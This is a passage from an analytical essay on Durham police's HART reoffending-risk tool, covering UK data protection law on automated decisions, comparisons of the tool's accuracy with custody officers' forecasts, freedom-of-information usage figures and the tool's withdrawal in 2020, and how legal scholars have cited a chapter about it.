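Scantamburlo and colleagues look to two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, for legal protections. Article 15 gives people access to data about themselves, and Article 22 provides safeguards against automated decisions, including a right to human intervention. Neither article applied to HART, because the GDPR does not cover police forces when they process data to deal with crime. In the UK, Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers that processing. It has its own right of access, which police can restrict to protect an investigation.

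As first enacted, Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, "Law enforcement processing", barred police from taking a decision with a significant adverse effect by automated means alone unless the law required or authorised it. When police took such a decision lawfully, they had to notify the person in writing, and the person had a month to ask for a reconsideration.

A purely advisory tool would have fallen outside these rules, but HART's position is less certain because of Checkpoint's entry condition. A lawyer could argue that excluding someone because of a forecast was an automated decision with serious consequences, since it removed a way to avoid prosecution. The force could reply that an officer or prosecutor still decided whether to bring a charge.

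Parliament rewrote the rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new version has applied in full since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which HART carried out.

The ban on significant decisions made by automation alone now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnicity, and even these are allowed with explicit consent or legal authority. For other significant decisions, a force may rely on automation alone if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Criminal history is not sensitive data in this sense, so a force could in principle now let a tool like HART make decisions without human involvement. The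 stricter rule might still apply if the tool used a neighbourhood code that indicated ethnicity.

The safeguards have a large exception. Police need not provide them if an exemption is needed to avoid prejudicing the prevention, investigation or prosecution of crime, among other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. This offers some protection against mistakes, but the suspect may never learn of the decision and so be unable to point out an error that only they would notice.

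Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" requires. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the same phrase in the UK's version of the GDPR. It doesn't govern police work under Part 3, but it suggests how the regulator thinks. According to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the person involved must understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must act before the decision takes effect. A custody officer who saw only the label produced by HART's 509 decision trees would probably not meet that standard.

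In 888 custody events in autumn 2016, Durham's officers made the same forecast as HART in only about 10% of the cases it rated high-risk. HART's forecasts were hidden from them, so this doesn't show what they would do after seeing one. Urwin told MPs that officers did go against the tool, but could not supply figures. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, a parliamentary committee later found that people using such technology in the justice system often failed to engage meaningfully with its output. Records of how often officers overrode HART, and in which direction, would be much better evidence that it was advisory than the developers' assurances.

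These safeguards still don't apply to a tool that really is advisory, even if it strongly influences the outcome. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that people often don't know when AI affects their rights, and called the law "patchy and confused". The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Its special adviser, Karen Yeung, co-edited the volume that includes the chapter.

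### Privacy and police intelligence

The chapter's main example for its last benchmark comes from New Orleans, where police used software from the American company Palantir to link people to gang members through criminal records and social media. Scantamburlo and colleagues worry that people who know about such monitoring will change what they post or whom they contact, so it threatens free expression as well as privacy.

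This has little to do with HART, which did not use social media. The technical remedies in the chapter don't fit HART well either. One is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of details in a published dataset to match at least *k* people. Another is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the results of an analysis are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included. Both protect people whose records contribute to a dataset or a statistic, but they can't protect a suspect from a forecast that has to use the suspect's own record.

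HART's count of police intelligence reports, which the chapter lists as a feature but does not discuss, is a more relevant example. An intelligence report may contain a solid observation or an unfounded tip. Urwin acknowledges critics who see intelligence as guesswork, speculation and hearsay, and says HART did not account for its quality. Five malicious tips would have carried more weight than a single well-supported report. People with low-risk forecasts had an average of 1.64 reports on file, compared with 46.58 for moderate risk and 70.93 for high risk.

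These averages don't show how much the count influenced forecasts, because people with many arrests attract more reports anyway. But intelligence reports are harder to contest than arrests. A suspect usually knows about an arrest and can dispute the record, but may not know that an intelligence report exists. The count also partly measures police attention, so it could reinforce itself, like the postcode. One ALGO-CARE question is whether the origin and quality of a tool's data are "sufficiently sound", and the count is hard to defend on that test because it ignores the quality of the reports.

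More accurate forecasts may require more intrusion into people's privacy. Urwin expected that adding data from national police databases would improve HART's accuracy. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that forces across the UK now plan to share far more intelligence with each other and are developing tools with Palantir to analyse data from mobile phones. A future version of HART built on that data might make fewer mistakes, but suspects would find it even harder to know what had counted against them.

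## What happened to HART and how the chapter has been cited

When Scantamburlo and colleagues wrote their chapter, they were still waiting for a test of whether HART forecast better than the custody officers it was meant to help. Urwin had measured only how often the officers and HART agreed. In autumn 2016, officers recorded their own forecasts for 888 custody events without seeing HART's.

### Officers against the model

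Urwin's percentages convert to these numbers of events:

| | Officer forecast high | Officer forecast moderate | Officer forecast low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HART forecast high** | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| **HART forecast moderate** | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| **HART forecast low** | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
| **All** | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

HART and the officers agreed in 499 events, or 56.2%. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because both gave most people a moderate forecast. Two forecasters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 45% of the time.

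Scantamburlo and colleagues report 1.58% agreement on high risk, which is easy to misread because it is the 14 shared high-risk forecasts as a percentage of all 888 events. Officers agreed with 14 of HART's 134 high-risk forecasts, or 10.45%. That is still very low, since chance would have produced about nine matches. HART also gave a low-risk forecast in 12 of the 57 events that officers rated high.

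Urwin suggests that officers preferred the moderate label because they feared the consequences of a mistake at either extreme. That may be right, but Barnes had built HART to use the high-risk label freely, so the gap doesn't show who was wrong. Urwin also reports problems with the software and with officers' willingness to fill in their forecasts, so the sample may not have been typical.

Barnes later compared the two for accuracy, using arrests from September 2016 to October 2017 and the two years after each. Police Professional reported his preliminary results in January 2022. The table sets them beside HART's results in the 2013 test:

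| | HART, 2013 | HART, 2016–17 | Officers, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.8% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that were correct | 78.6% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Reported success on serious reoffending | unclear | 89.8% | 81.2% |

HART's overall lead was 1.6 percentage points. The press reports did not include the number of events, which matters because in a sample of 888 a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

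HART's lead over the officers in overall accuracy probably came entirely from its low-risk forecasts. If both used the low-risk label as often as they had in autumn 2016, HART's better record on those forecasts would have given it an advantage of about 2.3 points in overall accuracy, which is more than its whole lead. In that case, the officers must have done at least as well as HART on everyone else. This isn't necessarily a failure, because HART was deliberately designed to give too many high-risk forecasts, which lowers its overall accuracy. A fair comparison would also count how many future serious offenders each called low risk and how many harmless people each called high risk.

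HART's overall accuracy was also nine points lower than in 2013. Its low-risk forecasts were as reliable as before, so most of the loss must have come from the moderate and high-risk forecasts. The model could have become out of date, since its construction data ended in 2012, but a difference between the two samples could also explain the drop.

### The 89.8% figure

According to Police Professional, HART "successfully predicted that 89.8 per cent" of those later brought back for a serious offence had been at high risk. Read literally, that figure is HART's sensitivity, which was 52.75% in 2013. It would be odd for sensitivity to rise so far while overall accuracy fell.

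The officers' figure of 81.2% makes the literal reading even harder to accept. In autumn 2016, officers gave a high-risk forecast in only 6.4% of events. If serious arrests followed about 12% of events, as in 2013, officers could have predicted at most 54% of those arrests, even with every high-risk forecast correct. They could have reached 81.2% only if they used the high-risk label much more often in the following months or if serious arrests became much rarer.

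Two other readings of the figure fit better. It could be the share of people with high-risk forecasts whom police arrested again for any offence, which was 88% for HART in 2013, or the share of future serious offenders who did not get a low-risk forecast, which was about 94%. Under either reading, HART identified fewer than nine in ten future serious offenders as high risk.

*AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022), a second news report, doesn't define the measure either. Its text is almost the same as the Police Professional report's, so both probably copied one press release. Barnes's full study, which had not yet been published, would need to define the measure.

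Barnes also argued that HART applied the same rules to everyone, while each officer develops different ones. Consistency is valuable and makes a tool easier to audit, but it also repeats any error in the rules. The reported results compare officers against HART, whereas Durham wanted officers to use HART's advice. To learn whether the advice helped, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officers who saw the forecasts with those of officers who didn't.

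### Scale of use and withdrawal

Durham Constabulary says it stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. Fair Trials, which published figures from a freedom of information request, says the force used it until 2021. The force's date is more precise, and the force made the decision itself. Fair Trials did not break its figures down by year, so they don't show which date is right.

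According to Fair Trials, HART assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times. The three risk categories, however, add up to 22,665:

| Forecast | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3,292 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | 12,262 | 54.1% |
| Low | 7,111 | 31.4% |
| Sum | 22,665 | 100% |

The two totals differ by a single digit, so one of them is probably a typing error. Fair Trials also describes the 3,292 high-risk forecasts as 3,292 people, but the figure must count assessments, because there were more moderate forecasts than people assessed by HART. Someone arrested several times could have received several high-risk forecasts.

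Fair Trials infers that people with high-risk forecasts were probably prosecuted instead of being offered rehabilitation. A high-risk forecast did make someone ineligible for Checkpoint, but the police still needed evidence to charge them. HART would have forecast high risk in six of Urwin's nine case studies from 2013, and in three of those six the police took no further action over the arrest that would have triggered the forecast. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they show why 3,292 is too high a count of people who lost a chance to avoid prosecution. Fair Trials asked Durham to release the number of people it charged after a HART assessment, which would be a much better measure of the harm.

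Fair Trials also called HART's 53.8% accuracy "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin". HART chose between three labels, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Always forecasting moderate is a tougher comparison, and would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. If outcomes were similar in 2016–17, HART did only five or six points better than that, and the officers did about four points better. Fair Trials' coin comparison was therefore wrong, but it had good reason to doubt how much the tool added.

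The force said it stopped using HART because of the resources needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model" so that it met ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials points out that police usually justify such tools as a way to save money and time. The expense was foreseeable, since Urwin had recommended in 2016 that the force consider how often to rebuild HART and what this would cost. The force did not mention HART's accuracy or the public criticism, though a small advantage in accuracy over its own officers would have made the expense harder to justify.

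### Who cites the chapter, and for what

Karen Yeung, one of the chapter's editors, drew on it in a later article on the law with Harkens, *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (2023). The article examines HART alongside the London Gangs Matrix, which scored suspected gang members, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

In the first part of the article, Yeung and Harkens quote the chapter's observation that the same principle, using a score to indicate how someone will behave, serves many purposes. They use it to support their claim that developers treat the setting in which a decision is made as irrelevant. A developer who moves a method from advertising to policing may then ignore the legal duties that come with police power. In the second part, they cite the chapter on HART's technical development, what a classifier is,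 and how a score and a cut-off produce a label.

In these passages the chapter serves as a technical explanation for lawyers, which was one of its main aims. Yeung and Harkens rely on Urwin and on Oswald and colleagues for their own criticisms of HART, and they go further than Scantamburlo and colleagues on two points.

The first concerns the balance of errors, which Scantamburlo and colleagues treat as a policy choice. Yeung and Harkens argue that the law limits that choice. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. HART's developers instead treated underestimating a person's risk as worse than overestimating it. Yeung and Harkens consider this an unjustified violation of the presumption of innocence.

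That argument is strongest where a forecast could keep someone in a cell. But the presumption of innocence mainly concerns whether a person committed a past offence, and English law already allows courts to refuse bail to prevent future ones. The presumption therefore doesn't directly imply that every forecast must lean towards low risk.

A footnote in the same article contains a better objection. Checkpoint accepted only people with moderate forecasts, so confusing a high-risk person with a low-risk one made no difference to who could join. Only mistakes that moved people into or out of the moderate group affected eligibility.

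The 2013 results show that the design fitted this purpose badly. HART gave a high or low forecast in about a third of the events where only a non-serious offence followed, so it would have excluded many of the people Checkpoint was meant for. Very dangerous errors, which the developers worked hardest to avoid, occurred in less than 1% of events and would not have changed anyone's eligibility.

Second, officials must base decisions on considerations that the law treats as relevant. Yeung and Harkens argue that an arrest is not an acceptable substitute for a crime, so a forecast of arrest may be legally irrelevant to a decision about future offending. They say developers should at the very least call such tools "arrest predictors". They apply this argument to detaining someone solely because of a forecast, which is harder to defend than Durham's use of HART alongside other information.

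A Dutch court ruled SyRI unlawful, and the UK's data protection regulator found that the Gangs Matrix broke data protection law. There are legal arguments against HART, but so far no court or regulator has ruled on them.

Other scholars who discuss HART often cite Oswald and colleagues instead of the chapter. In *Algorithms, policing, and race*, Ugwudike cites their article for an example of technology that predicts individual offending, and argues that removing race from a tool does not make it neutral. In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) cites the same article on HART and on the risks of predictions about individuals.

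Their choice of that source is understandable, since its co-authors Urwin and Barnes could describe HART as insiders. Their closeness to the tool is also a weakness, and Yeung and Harkens say they do not understand why the article declared no potential conflict of interest. Scantamburlo and colleagues had no such connection, but they depended on the developers' data.

Marciniak's own research helps show how officers behave when they can see a score, a question the HART studies left open. He interviewed seven officers in another English force, which had used automated risk scores since 2016. The officers checked the scores against their own knowledge and sometimes set them aside, but they also feared blame if they ignored a score and something went wrong. Most were enthusiastic users whom a manager had suggested, so other officers may behave differently. Still, their fear of blame shows how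 a tool can put pressure on officers even when they formally make the decisions.

That force had also avoided two of HART's weaknesses. Its scores counted only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before a court, so a dropped arrest did not count against anyone. Officers could open a spreadsheet that explained how the software calculated the risk of reoffending. A police force can therefore predict individual offending without copying HART's treatment of arrests or its 509 trees, though Marciniak did not test whether the scores were accurate or fair.

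### Individual crime prediction in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime that already rests on objective and verifiable facts. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a tool like HART. HART profiled people to predict future offences, so the exemption does not fit it well, but a force could argue that the officer's judgement meant the assessment did not rest solely on profiling. The Act does not govern British policing, where the limits come mainly from data protection, equality and public law. Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022), in *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, described individual risk scores at Avon and Somerset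 Police and West Yorkshire Police, and knew of no complete list of the tools in use. In 2026, Computer Weekly reported plans to pool police intelligence, which suggests that forces will have more data for such predictions.
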